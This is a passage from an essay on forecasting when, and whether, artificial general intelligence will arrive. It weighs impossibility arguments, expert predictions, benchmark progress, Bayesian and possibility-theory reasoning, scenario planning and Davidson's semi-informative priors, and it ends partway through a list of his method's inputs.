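Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that anything engineers build in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call present systems "decoys", which look human until someone tests them rigorously. They also rule out building a mind in parts, such as language and then reasoning, because a fast way to build and join the parts would be a fast way to build the whole. If they are right, AGI is feasible in principle but f is close to zero, at least for systems that learn from human behaviour. The theorem does not cover brain emulation, since someone who scans a brain has information that Dr. Ingenia lacks.

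### Whose behaviour is in the data?

In step 2, M receives data from an arbitrary puzzle instead of data about people. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that this breaks the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof needs a method that works for any D from which a computer can sample quickly. A method that learns well from human data but fails on Hirahara's puzzles could exist without contradiction. The proof shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

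Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if it were sound, would also rule out learning tasks that computers already perform. The mathematics stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images. The proof would then imply that no computer can learn to classify those photographs in a reasonable time, but computers have been doing so since 2012. The same reasoning would make it intractable to learn whether an image is darker or lighter than a medium grey.

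The ImageNet systems succeeded because their designers built in assumptions that suit natural images. Human behaviour has structure too. Chess players nearly always make legal moves, and people writing English rarely produce random letters. A learner that exploits such structure can solve problems that are too hard for a blind search.

Van Rooij stresses that the proof covers only distributions from which a computer can sample quickly, and that human behaviour belongs to that class if the brain computes efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that the class also contains much that no human would produce, such as the output of cryptographic functions designed to be unlearnable. A defender of the theorem could respond that people can compute such functions with pen and paper, but people usually write down the intermediate steps, which would make learning easier. Programs for the known functions also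 already exist and could be included in the training data. Excluding these steps and programs would make the problem harder, but only by making it artificial.

Assuming ideal conditions also does not make the theorem a lower limit on the difficulty real engineers face. Perfect data make Dr. Ingenia's task easier than theirs, but having to handle every possible distribution may make it much harder.

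A repaired proof would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that no built-in assumptions could make such behaviour learnable. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that such a proof is impossible, or that human behaviour is learnable. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the theorem, also published his objection in 2026.

The theorem's low standard is also a problem for the argument. Nearly every possible string of characters is gibberish as an answer to a question, so random guessing almost never gives a human-like reply. Language models give one far more often. Van Rooij and colleagues can answer that the theorem is about how performance changes as situations become more complex, and that success at today's level of complexity doesn't prove success at the next. That is true, but it means the theorem gives no date or level of complexity at which progress must stop.

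In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from human origins. Suppose no physical process can tractably produce beings with human-level language. The Earth produced humans, so either the usual assumptions about intractability are false or humans are the result of an almost impossibly lucky accident, which is the selection problem again. Guerzhoy would rather doubt the assumptions. His argument applies only to critics who think every physical route is intractable, because evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour.

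With the gap in the proof unrepaired, the theorem gives a forecaster little reason to lower f.

### Possible but not worth the cost

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that strong AI, meaning a machine with a mind like a person's, was possible in principle but would cost more than it was worth. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he expected people to build intelligent tools rather than artificial colleagues. People already have plenty of conscious colleagues, and a tool with no interests of its own is easier to control.

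This argument would lower f if nobody could afford AGI, but it would only cap G(t) if people preferred to buy something else. Dennett's point about tools is about what people want, which can change, and some investors already want AGI enough to fund companies that pursue it.

Dennett was also discussing a more demanding kind of AI than most forecasters' definitions of AGI require. A system that did most economically valuable work could count as AGI under OpenAI's charter even if it had no consciousness or goals of its own and was therefore what Dennett called a tool.

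### The claim that language models will not get there

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, expects machines to reach human-level intelligence, but not through language models. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposes systems that learn how the world behaves, largely from video and other sensory data, and use this "world model" to plan by predicting the results of their actions. In September 2026, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, he still called language models "not a viable path". Guerzhoy classes this as a claim about learning, because a large enough network could represent a world model and the dispute is over whether it could learn one from text alone.

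LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate as a language model writes. If each word has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n words stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, that probability is 37% for 100 words and 0.004% for 1,000. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Newer models check and revise their work before answering, so neither assumption holds for them.

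Suppose a forecaster puts f, the probability that AGI is feasible, at 0.95. If it is feasible, she gives it a 50% chance of arriving within ten years if present methods are enough, and 10% if it needs a new one. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that present methods are enough, G is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.34, and her forecast, f × G, is 32%. If LeCun persuades her to lower that 60% to 10%, G falls to 0.14 and her forecast to 13%, while f stays at 0.95. Most AI researchers who answered a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence shared LeCun's doubts about scaling, but their answers don't show that they doubt AGI is feasible.

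### What an expert's "impossible" is worth

Simon Newcomb, the most prominent American astronomer of his time, argued in articles from 1901 to 1903 that practical flight by heavy machines was probably beyond reach. He reasoned that doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice the load. He allowed that a new metal or an unknown force might make such flight practical, but the Wright brothers flew in December 1903 without either. Newcomb's scaling rule is correct, but lift also grows with the square of speed, and a larger machine need not be a scaled-up copy of a smaller one.

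In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, whose work had revealed the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the method he had in mind, since firing particles at atoms used far more energy than it released because nearly all the particles missed. The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of a chain reaction, in which each neutron that splits a nucleus releases more neutrons. A team in Chicago produced one in 1942.

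These stories are weak evidence that experts who call something impossible are usually wrong, though writers on AI often use them to suggest this. People remember the stories because the experts were wrong. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines or proposed solutions to three ancient geometry problems, including squaring the circle. It was right about all four, but people rarely tell that story. Ten famous errors would mean an error rate of 50% if experts had made twenty declarations of impossibility, but only 1% if they had made a thousand.

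How much a forecaster should learn from experts calling something impossible depends on how much more often they say this about infeasible things than about feasible ones. Suppose they say it about 60% of infeasible things and 20% of feasible things. A forecaster who began with f at 0.9, or odds of nine to one, should then lower the odds to three to one, which makes f 0.75. If the rates were 60% and 50%, f would fall only to 0.88. Nobody can calculate the real rates from anecdotes.

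An expert's reasons for declaring something impossible are usually more informative than the expert's reputation. A physical law later supported the Academy's rejection of perpetual motion, and mathematicians eventually proved the geometry problems insoluble. Newcomb and Rutherford had good arguments against particular methods. Most objections to AGI resemble theirs, and the only one that relies on a theorem has a gap in its proof.

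Experts also disagree with one another, so a forecaster who defers only to those who say "never" has already chosen which experts to believe. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a commentary in *Nature* in which two philosophers and two other researchers argue that, by reasonable standards, generally intelligent artificial systems already exist. Sarma and colleagues find that even people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often disagree about timelines.

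### Barriers that recent systems have passed

In a 2022 interview, LeCun said that a language model, however large, would never learn some things from text, such as the fact that pushing a table also moves an object on it. Within about a year, models were answering such questions correctly.

The ARC-AGI puzzles tested a broader claim, that systems trained on huge amounts of text can only repeat or recombine what they have seen. Each puzzle has a new rule that the solver must infer from a few examples. When ARC Prize launched its competition in 2024, it said that progress towards AGI had stalled and needed new ideas. It has since verified a score of 98% on the original puzzles for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the game worlds of ARC-AGI-3, the best score among leading models rose from 0.5% at the test's release in March 2026 to 30% in July. Astra then scored 62.7% in the standard setup in September.

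These results refute the claim that systems built on language models cannot cope with unfamiliar puzzles. They leave open whether text prediction alone is enough, because the newer models also learn by trial and error and reason at length before answering. ARC Prize may have been right that progress needed new ideas, but if so, those ideas arrived quickly.

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems written by mathematicians, with answers that a computer can check. When the first problems appeared in 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest to remain beyond AI for at least several years. Its developer, Epoch AI, added an even harder tier in July 2025, on which the best system scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier and then solved the last problem that no AI had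 yet solved. Nautilus describes a success outside tests, in which a model supplied the main idea for solving a decades-old problem about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which none divides another.

Long mathematical solutions are hard to reconcile with LeCun's formula for accumulating errors, at least in its simple form. They don't affect Lucas and Penrose's argument, because a machine could prove any number of difficult theorems and there could still be one that it cannot prove but a person can see is true. They also don't show whether a system could choose worthwhile questions itself, since FrontierMath supplies the questions.

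ARC-AGI-3 bears more directly on LeCun's concern about world models, because a system has to work out how each game behaves by acting in it. But a system could master all of these small, fixed games and still be unable to learn, as a child does, how to clear a table without breaking anything.

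## Whether failing to rule AGI out makes it likely

Nobody has found a sound proof that AGI is impossible. This state, in which people have looked for a decisive reason against something and found none, is called non-exclusion, and some people treat it as a reason to expect AGI. Their inference runs:

1. Nobody has found a decisive reason why AGI cannot arrive by a given date.
2. Therefore AGI will probably arrive by that date.

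Failing to rule AGI out does not make it likely, because something can be possible but improbable. In a lottery with a million tickets, any ticket could win, but each one will almost certainly lose. Similarly, nothing rules out the first AGI arriving in 2031, in 2032 or in 2033, but these cannot all be likely, since three chances of more than 50% would add up to more than 150%. Nothing rules out a world without AGI in 2050 either, so the same inference would make AGI by 2050 both likely and unlikely.

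An extra premise, such as "most things of this kind happen unless something prevents them", could justify inferring that AGI is likely from the failure to rule it out. That premise is true of scheduled trains, and anyone who knows of no strike or storm can reasonably expect tomorrow's train to run. But that expectation is based on the record of past trains, and a forecaster would need a comparable record for AGI.

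A milder version of the inference gives AGI an even chance because there is no decisive evidence either way. The probability depends on how the forecaster divides up the outcomes. If the outcomes are "AGI by 2050" and "no AGI by 2050", each gets 50%. If they are "by 2050", "later" and "never", AGI by 2050 gets a third. If she splits "never" into "infeasible" and "feasible but never built", it gets a quarter, even though she has learned nothing new.

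### Possibility as an upper limit

In *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility* (1978), the engineer Lotfi Zadeh proposes a mathematical theory that distinguishes possibility from probability. The theory gives each outcome a degree of possibility between 0 and 1. Zadeh illustrates the difference with the number of eggs that a man named Hans eats for breakfast. The possibility of each number is how easily Hans can eat that many, and its probability is how likely he is to do so.

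| Eggs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hans could easily eat four eggs, but he never does. The probabilities of his eating each number of eggs must add up to 1, while the possibilities, which measure how easily he could eat each number, add up to 6, because making it easier to eat one number of eggs doesn't make it harder to eat another.

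Zadeh connects the two scales only loosely. He measures how well a set of probabilities p₁, …, pₙ agrees with a set of possibilities π₁, …, πₙ by the sum π₁p₁ + … + πₙpₙ. For Hans's actual habits the sum is 1. If Hans instead had an even chance of eating two eggs or eight, the sum would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.6. Zadeh says the measure expresses a rough observation, not a precise law, that when something becomes less possible it tends to become less probable, but not the other way round.

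Later researchers made the loose connection strict by defining the possibility of an event as an upper limit on its probability, an approach summarised in IRIT's *Quantitative possibility theory*. Ha-Duong (2006), in *Scenarios, probability and possible futures*, applies this to long-range planning and stresses that the admissible probabilities extend from this limit down to zero. The lower limit is a separate quantity called necessity, which equals 1 minus the possibility that the event does not happen.

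Suppose the event is AGI by 2040. If nothing rules it out, its possibility is 1, so its probability is at most 1. If nothing rules out the absence of AGI by 2040 either, the necessity of AGI is 1 − 1, or 0, so its probability is at least 0. The forecaster can therefore still assign any probability. Removing an obstacle might raise the upper limit from 0.4 to 1, but a probability of 0.05 is allowed in either case. To raise the lower limit, she needs a reason to doubt that 2040 could pass without AGI. If she put the possibility of no AGI by 2040 at 0.3, the probability of AGI would have to be at least 0.7.

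Possibility theory is less useful for combining separate routes to AGI, because it treats a group of outcomes as only as possible as its most possible member. A second route adds nothing unless it is more possible than the first, whereas probabilities accumulate. If brain emulation and machine learning each had an independent 20% chance of producing AGI by some date, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.8², or 36%. Choosing degrees of possibility for AGI would also be as much a matter of judgement as choosing probabilities.

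### Nordmann's criticism of "if and then"

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, describes how a single sentence can make a remote possibility look inevitable. The sentence begins with a technology that people might develop and ends with a consequence that they must deal with now, and by then readers have forgotten that the technology is only a possibility.

Nordmann mainly criticises writers on nanotechnology and human enhancement. If people could ever halt ageing, for example, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Nordmann warns that this conditional point can turn into the claim that anyone who doubts the research is already complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

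Nordmann also cites draft workshop minutes on devices that let paralysed people spell out words through brain signals. Patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 about four years later. According to the minutes, the devices might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann objected that nobody had shown that the trend would continue, and that controlling a device through concentration was not a first step towards transmitting thoughts. In 2023 two research teams reported implants that let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. The 2020 date was too early, but the technology was less remote than his criticism suggests. His second objection still stands, because the implants detect attempts to speak rather than thoughts.

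Nordmann also criticises Bostrom's 2006 essay on AI. Bostrom wrote that assuming AI was impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He concluded that it was important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann says Bostrom infers equal probability from a lack of certainty, and compares this to demanding that biologists either prove evolution absolutely or accept creationism as its equal.

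That reading is harsher than Bostrom's words require. It is unwarranted to assume that a die will land on six, and also unwarranted to assume that it won't, even though the second outcome is five times as likely. Bostrom also concluded only that people should consider the possibility of AI within 50 years, which they might have good reason to do even if its probability were 5%.

Nordmann is more convincing when he separates physical from technical possibility, which are close to feasibility in principle and practical feasibility. He accuses promoters of nanotechnology of assuming that engineers can build whatever physics allows. In a forecast of AGI, the same assumption would set f, the probability that AGI is practically feasible, at 1 if no known law of physics ruled AGI out.

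He wants people to ask why they should accept a promised future, how credible it is, and whether the technology would solve a problem they already have. He considers ethical concern a scarce resource, and thinks speculation about thought-reading machines has distracted people from existing treatments such as deep brain stimulation, which can alter a patient's mood at the flick of a switch. He says the public and politicians first became convinced that global warming was real or highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it.

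Nordmann's criticism shows that a vivid account of AGI's consequences is no evidence that AGI is coming. It doesn't show that AGI is improbable, because that would require evidence about AI, and his argument is about reasoning. He also accepts extrapolations as reasonable when they underlie research that somebody is already funding. Extrapolations to AGI now meet that condition, since several companies are spending heavily to build it, but this spending is evidence of what investors believe and doesn't show that the engineers will succeed.

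### Deutsch on the growth of knowledge

The physicist David Deutsch argues that AGI must be possible, which is a far stronger claim than that it can't be ruled out. His reason, given in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, is that a computer with enough time and memory could imitate any physical object. This principle, the universality of computation, is close to the physical Church–Turing thesis and, like that thesis, supports only feasibility in principle.

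In the same essay, Deutsch wrote that the field had made no progress towards AGI in six decades, and that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming one than Alan Turing would have been. But he thought it plausible that only one idea was missing. He argued that humans can create new explanations and apes cannot, so the information for how to do it must lie in the few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. On this view, nobody can say when someone will have the missing idea.

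Deutsch explains why in an interview with Joe Walker, *Against Bayesianism*. Future events depend on future knowledge, and anyone who could predict the content of a discovery would already have made it. Someone in 1900 forecasting future energy production would have left out nuclear power, because physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could be a source of energy. Even if she had learned that nuclear power was coming, she would not have foreseen that an environmental movement would oppose it, and she might have predicted that it would replace fossil fuels and prevent global warming.

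Deutsch extends this to probabilities in a passage that Zender quotes. He holds that no good explanation can predict even "the probability of an outcome" when new knowledge will significantly affect events. If he is right, no forecaster can justify a value for G(t), the probability that AGI arrives by date t if it is feasible.

Deutsch's logical point covers only the content of a discovery, however, and a forecaster can predict that somebody will make a discovery without knowing what it will be. A forecaster in 1900 could not have described a nuclear reactor, but she could have noticed how many new sources and uses of energy the previous century had brought and given some probability to another within fifty years. Deutsch would reject this reasoning because he rejects induction, which means inferring the future from the past. Most forecasters accept that past cases carry some information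 about future ones, since otherwise they could not estimate the timing of any invention.

Deutsch himself comes close to making a forecast. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge creation and its risks*, a summary of a talk he gave in Cambridge, lists among the points he discussed that AGI is inevitable but very hard, with no sign of being imminent. Anyone who accepts that last point will give AGI a low probability for the next few years. Calling AGI inevitable also goes beyond what universality can support, since people might die out or ban the research before anyone found the missing idea.

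### What an unsuccessful search is worth

Failing to rule AGI out can still be evidence for it. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search for obstacles was to find one if it existed. Someone who glances into a dark garage and sees no car has learned little about whether one is there, but if she switches on the light and still sees none, she can be almost certain that there isn't one.

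Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the effect. Let f be the probability that AGI is feasible before the search, and let d be the chance that the search would find a real obstacle. Assume for now that the searchers never report an obstacle that isn't there. They can then find nothing in two ways:

- AGI is feasible, so there is no obstacle to find. The probability of this is f.
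- AGI is infeasible, but the search misses the obstacle. The probability of this is (1 − f)(1 − d).

The revised probability of feasibility is the first of these divided by their total:

f′ = f / [f + (1 − f)(1 − d)].

Suppose the initial probability that AGI is feasible, f, is 0.5. If a search that would detect 30% of real obstacles finds none, the probability rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.35), or 59%. If the search would detect 90% of them, it rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 91%. If nobody has really searched, the detection rate d is 0 and the probability stays at 50%.

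An unsuccessful search multiplies the odds of feasibility by 1/(1 − d), which is about 1.4 for the weaker search and 10 for the stronger one. The resulting odds still depend on the odds before the search.

| f before the search | After a search that detects 30% of obstacles | After a search that detects 90% of obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 53% |
| 50% | 59% | 91% |
| 90% | 93% | 99% |

None of this makes AGI likely soon. If G for the next ten years is 0.1, a forecaster who started with f at 0.5 and raised it to 0.91 after the stronger search would put the probability of arrival in that period at 0.91 × 0.1, or about 9%. A perfect search would raise f to 1 and her forecast only to 10%. She would need evidence about timing to raise it much higher.

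The difficult part is estimating d, which varies with the kind of obstacle. Mathematicians and physicists have a good chance of noticing that an idea contradicts itself or breaks a known law. They have a much smaller chance of noticing that AGI needs an algorithm too obscure for anyone to find, because they can't easily tell such an algorithm from a fairly simple one that no one has found yet.

Suppose a forecaster puts f at 50% and divides the other 50% equally between obstacles of principle, which a search would detect 80% of the time, and practical obstacles, which it would detect 10% of the time. The chance that an obstacle of principle exists and the search misses it is 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.05. For a practical obstacle, it is 0.25 × 0.9, or 0.225. If the search finds nothing, her f rises to 0.5 / 0.775, about 65%. Practical obstacles now make up more than four-fifths of her doubt, up from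 half. Further arguments about the laws of physics would change her estimate very little, whereas attempts to build AGI, successful or not, could change it a lot.

Several searches for obstacles to AGI are better than one only if they cover different possible obstacles. Five independent searches that each detect 30% of obstacles would together detect 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, and finding nothing would raise f, the probability that AGI is feasible, from 50% to 86%. If five groups of philosophers all examine Gödel's theorem, their combined search may detect little more than 30%. Researchers who want AGI to be possible may look less carefully than critics who want to prove it impossible, so work by critics such as Penrose and van Rooij increases d, the probability of detecting an obstacle if one exists, even when their arguments fail.

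Critics sometimes report obstacles that don't exist, and the formula so far ignores this. If they would do so with probability a when AGI is feasible, their silence multiplies the odds that AGI is feasible by (1 − a)/(1 − d) instead. A group that announced an obstacle 30% of the time whether or not one existed would provide no information by keeping quiet. Critics have announced several obstacles to AGI, so the value of their search depends on how well other people have checked those announcements, as Guerzhoy did with the intractability theorem.

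Deutsch would object to the whole calculation. He told Walker that Bayes's theorem is true but that theories do not have probabilities. "AGI is practically feasible" is closer to a theory than to a claim about the roll of a die. A forecaster can reply that f is only her degree of confidence, and that the formula keeps her from changing it inconsistently. But the formula cannot show that her starting value was right.

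### Cromwell's rule

According to Cromwell's rule, a principle of probability, people should give a probability of exactly 0 or 1 only to statements that are logically true or false. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell, who wrote to the Church of Scotland in 1650 asking its leaders to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

No evidence can move someone away from a probability of zero or one. Lindley's example was the claim that the Moon is made of green cheese. Someone who gives it a probability of zero would still do so if astronauts came back with samples of the cheese, because Bayes's rule multiplies her starting odds, and zero times anything is zero. If she had started at one in a million, and the samples were a billion times more likely on the cheese theory than on its rivals, her odds would become a thousand to one in favour.

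Cromwell's rule is therefore a good reason not to set f at zero, but it gives no reason to choose 50% over one in a million, since new evidence can change either estimate. "You can't rule it out" is often correct as a statement of the rule, but it is compatible with thinking that AGI will almost certainly never arrive. A forecaster who wants a minimum above zero needs further evidence, such as the history of other ambitious research goals, which Tom Davidson used to derive a lower bound.

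The rule also applies to people who are sure that AGI is feasible. Someone who set f at exactly 1 before any AGI existed could not lower it even if someone found a valid proof of intractability.

### Outcomes that people have imagined

People who think hard about a possibility may come to find it more probable without learning anything new. The psychologist John Carroll (1978) tested this before the 1976 American presidential election. He asked some participants to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then rated it more likely than the others did. In a second experiment, participants imagined either a good or a bad season for the University of Pittsburgh's football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would play in a major bowl game, which is a reward for success.

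Carroll attributed this to the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging an event to be likely when it comes to mind easily. Imagining the event once makes it easier to bring to mind again. Carroll assigned each participant an outcome to imagine, so the difference could not come from Carter's supporters choosing to imagine Carter winning.

To study the effect of detail, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked Stanford students for the probability that a death in the United States was due to various causes. The average answer for "natural causes" as a single category was 58%. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the average answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the average was 32% as a single category, but the averages for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%.

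The categories covered the same deaths in both cases, so at least one answer in each pair was wrong. Over 90% of American deaths are from natural causes, so listing specific diseases made the students' estimates more accurate, while listing accidents and homicides made them less accurate. Detail can remind people of something they had overlooked, or it can lead them to give more weight to something they had already counted.

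Experts also tend to judge outcomes more likely after imagining how they could happen. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock had specialists on Canada and Japan work through detailed scenarios for each country, including some in which Quebec seceded and some in which Canada held together. Afterwards they gave higher probabilities to many of the outcomes, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 1. The effect was larger among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas, than among the hedgehogs, who explain most things through one big idea. Foxes forecast better in his other tests, but their readiness to consider many scenarios seems to have made them more susceptible here.

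A detailed story about the arrival of AGI may make it seem more likely to readers, even though each added detail makes the story as a whole less probable. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole scenario has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of happening. Ha-Duong quotes Adam Kahane, who worked on scenarios for the oil company Shell, as saying that any given scenario has only an "infinitesimal probability" of being right.

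Sceptics can mislead themselves in the same way by listing everything that might stop AGI, from power shortages to a ban. One safeguard is to estimate the probabilities of all outcomes together, including those without a memorable story, and make them total 100%. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to AGI by 2040, 50% to a long technical plateau without AGI by then, and 40% to every other future without it. These add up to 150%. If she scales them down in proportion so that they total 100%, AGI by 2040 falls to 40%. The scaled figures are consistent, but they may still be poor estimates.

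### Preparing for what might happen

Planners often work with possibilities without deciding how probable they are. Ha-Duong calls a description of a future a scenario if it has no probability attached, and a forecast if it does. A scenario can help people recognise an event in time. On the morning of December 7, 1941, two American radar operators in Hawaii detected a very large signal to the north, but the untrained officer on duty dismissed their report. An hour later, 183 Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor. An officer who had rehearsed such an attack might have taken the signal seriously, even if he thought one unlikely.

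Leaving out the probabilities can cause problems, as it did in climate science. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions and called them all "equally sound". When it combined these with its estimates of how strongly the climate responds to emissions, the top of its range for warming by 2100 rose from 3.5°C to 5.8°C, without much new scientific knowledge. Critics said that readers would pick scenarios arbitrarily or treat them as equally probable. Two groups soon published probabilistic ranges instead, with upper limits of 4.5°C and 4.9°C. Defenders of the scenarios replied that nobody could assign reliable probabilities to social and economic trends so far ahead.

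Google DeepMind has planned for AGI as a possibility. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They are highly uncertain about timing but find it "plausible" that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They therefore favour safety measures that engineers could add quickly to current training methods, so that something would be ready whenever it was needed.

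Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier that would stop AI at the human level, so they treat more powerful systems as a serious possibility to prepare for. Their conclusion is that people should prepare for such systems, not that the systems are likely. It also depends on how much harm a lack of preparation could do. They argue that when the potential harms are severe, people have to prepare before they have clear evidence of the dangerous abilities, because it would be too late once the harm had been observed.

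Even so, they do not prepare for everything that is possible. They prioritize risks where they can foresee how the necessary abilities might arise, and leave more speculative ones to later research. They also assume that AI will not leap in a single step from chatbots to systems that make all human work obsolete. Such a leap is logically possible, so they must be relying on a rough judgement that it is improbable.

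Sarma and colleagues at RAND recommend the same approach to governments. They compare AGI to a conflict over Taiwan or an attack like that of September 11, 2001. Defence planners prepare for such events without first agreeing on a probability. The planners select scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and require preparation. "Plausible" again implies a minimum probability, though nobody attaches a number to it.

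A simple calculation shows when this is enough. Suppose a preparation costs C and would prevent a loss of L if AGI arrived by a certain date. Ignoring other benefits and any aversion to risk, it is worth paying for if the probability of arrival is greater than C/L. With invented figures and a loss of $1 billion in each case, the break-even probabilities might be:

| Preparation | Cost | Break-even probability |
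|---|---|---|
| Writing a contingency plan | $1 million | 0.1% |
| Building a centre to test AI systems | $100 million | 10% |
| Retraining a large workforce | $600 million | 60% |

Two officials who put the chance of AGI by that date at 3% and 30% can still agree to write the plan and not to retrain the workforce. Their disagreement matters only for the decision about the testing centre. When an action costs very little and the possible loss is very large, almost any credible probability is enough to justify acting, and arguing over whether it is 3% or 30% wastes time. But a one-in-a-billion chance would not justify even the plan.

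Officials also need probabilities when a preparation could do harm. Halting data centre construction, for example, might prevent a disaster if AGI arrives soon but cause serious economic losses if it does not. Because both outcomes are possible, possibility alone cannot settle the decision, and officials have to compare how large and how likely each loss is. They face the same problem when they have money or attention for only one of several dangers, which is another form of Nordmann's complaint about speculative ethics.

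Officials can sometimes put off estimating how likely AGI is by waiting for evidence. Sarma and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on events that would prompt a reassessment, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or automating more than half of AI research. Officials could adjust workforce policy as job losses appear, but they would have to adopt safety measures earlier, in response to changes in what AI systems can do. Waiting works only if the warning leaves enough time to act. If a testing centre takes three years to build and the agreed event is likely to come only a year before AGI, officials have to decide on the centre before the event, using whatever probability of AGI they can defend at the time.

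## Estimating from how long other research goals took

Scientists and engineers have often reached ambitious goals within decades. Some forecasters infer that a goal deserves a fair starting probability if most experts consider it feasible and a serious field is pursuing it. For AGI, this reasoning gives a first estimate of G(t), the probability that AGI arrives by date t if it is feasible, without considering what AI systems can do.

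Davidson (2021) turns this idea into a method in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*. In a summary for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he imagines someone who went into isolation when AI research began. Each year she learns only how fast the field is growing and that nobody has built AGI yet. He asks what probability she should give to AGI being built by a given year. By AGI he means one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

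### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on every day so far. She wants the probability that it will rise tomorrow. If she divides the number of sunrises by the number of days, she gets 100%, even after only two days. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

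(s + 1)/(n + 2).

After two sunrises in two days, this gives 3/4.

The rule follows from assuming that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely at the start. The probability that n trials all fail is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all values of p, which is 1/(n + 1). The probability that n + 1 trials all fail is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second probability by the first gives the chance that the next trial fails after n failures, (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the chance that it succeeds is 1/(n + 2).

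To apply the rule to AGI, a forecaster can treat each year of research as a trial. If the count starts from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, usually taken as the start of the field, 64 trials had failed by the end of 2020. The rule then gives AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in 2021 and about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036.

Davidson rejects these figures because the rule is far too optimistic about the early years. Under the rule, the researchers at Dartmouth, with no failures yet to count, should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly. The early optimism also inflates later forecasts, because under the rule only past failures count as a reason for doubt. The same reasoning would lead someone to expect a month-old building to stand for about another month, even if she knew that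 most buildings last for decades.

The result also depends on the arbitrary length of a trial. If each trial lasts a month instead of a year, the probability of AGI in the first ten years rises from 91% to 99%. If each lasts two years, it falls to 83%.

### Davidson's replacement

Davidson replaces Laplace's 50% with a first-trial probability, q, which is the chance of success in the first year of research. In the version he uses most, the chance of success in the next year after n failed years is

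1/(1/q + n).

In Laplace's rule, q is 1/2. Davidson prefers about 1/300, which amounts to starting the count with one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures.

If q is 1/300, the chance of failure is 299/300 in the first year, 300/301 in the second, and so on up to 398/399 in the hundredth. The product of these fractions is 299/399, or about 75%, because each numerator after the first cancels the previous denominator. The chance of AGI within the first 100 years is therefore about 25%.

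If 2026 ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failures. The chance of success in 2027 will then be 1/370, and the chance of success by the end of 2036 will be 1 − 369/379, or about 2.6%. Laplace's rule would give 12% for the same ten years.

The 70 failures lower the estimate only slightly. In 1956 the same formula gave a 3.2% chance of AGI within ten years, and it now gives 2.6%. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries has little reason to change her mind after 70 years without it. Davidson concludes that past failures alone cannot justify a very low forecast, and that anyone whose forecast is about 1% must have been very pessimistic from the start or be relying on other evidence.

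The formula implies that AGI will arrive eventually if research continues, so it gives a value for G(t) but not for f, the probability that AGI is feasible. Davidson separately gives the possibility that AGI is impossible an initial weight of 10% in his main forecast.

His full method has four inputs:

- **First-trial probability (q):** how likely success seemed in the first trial.
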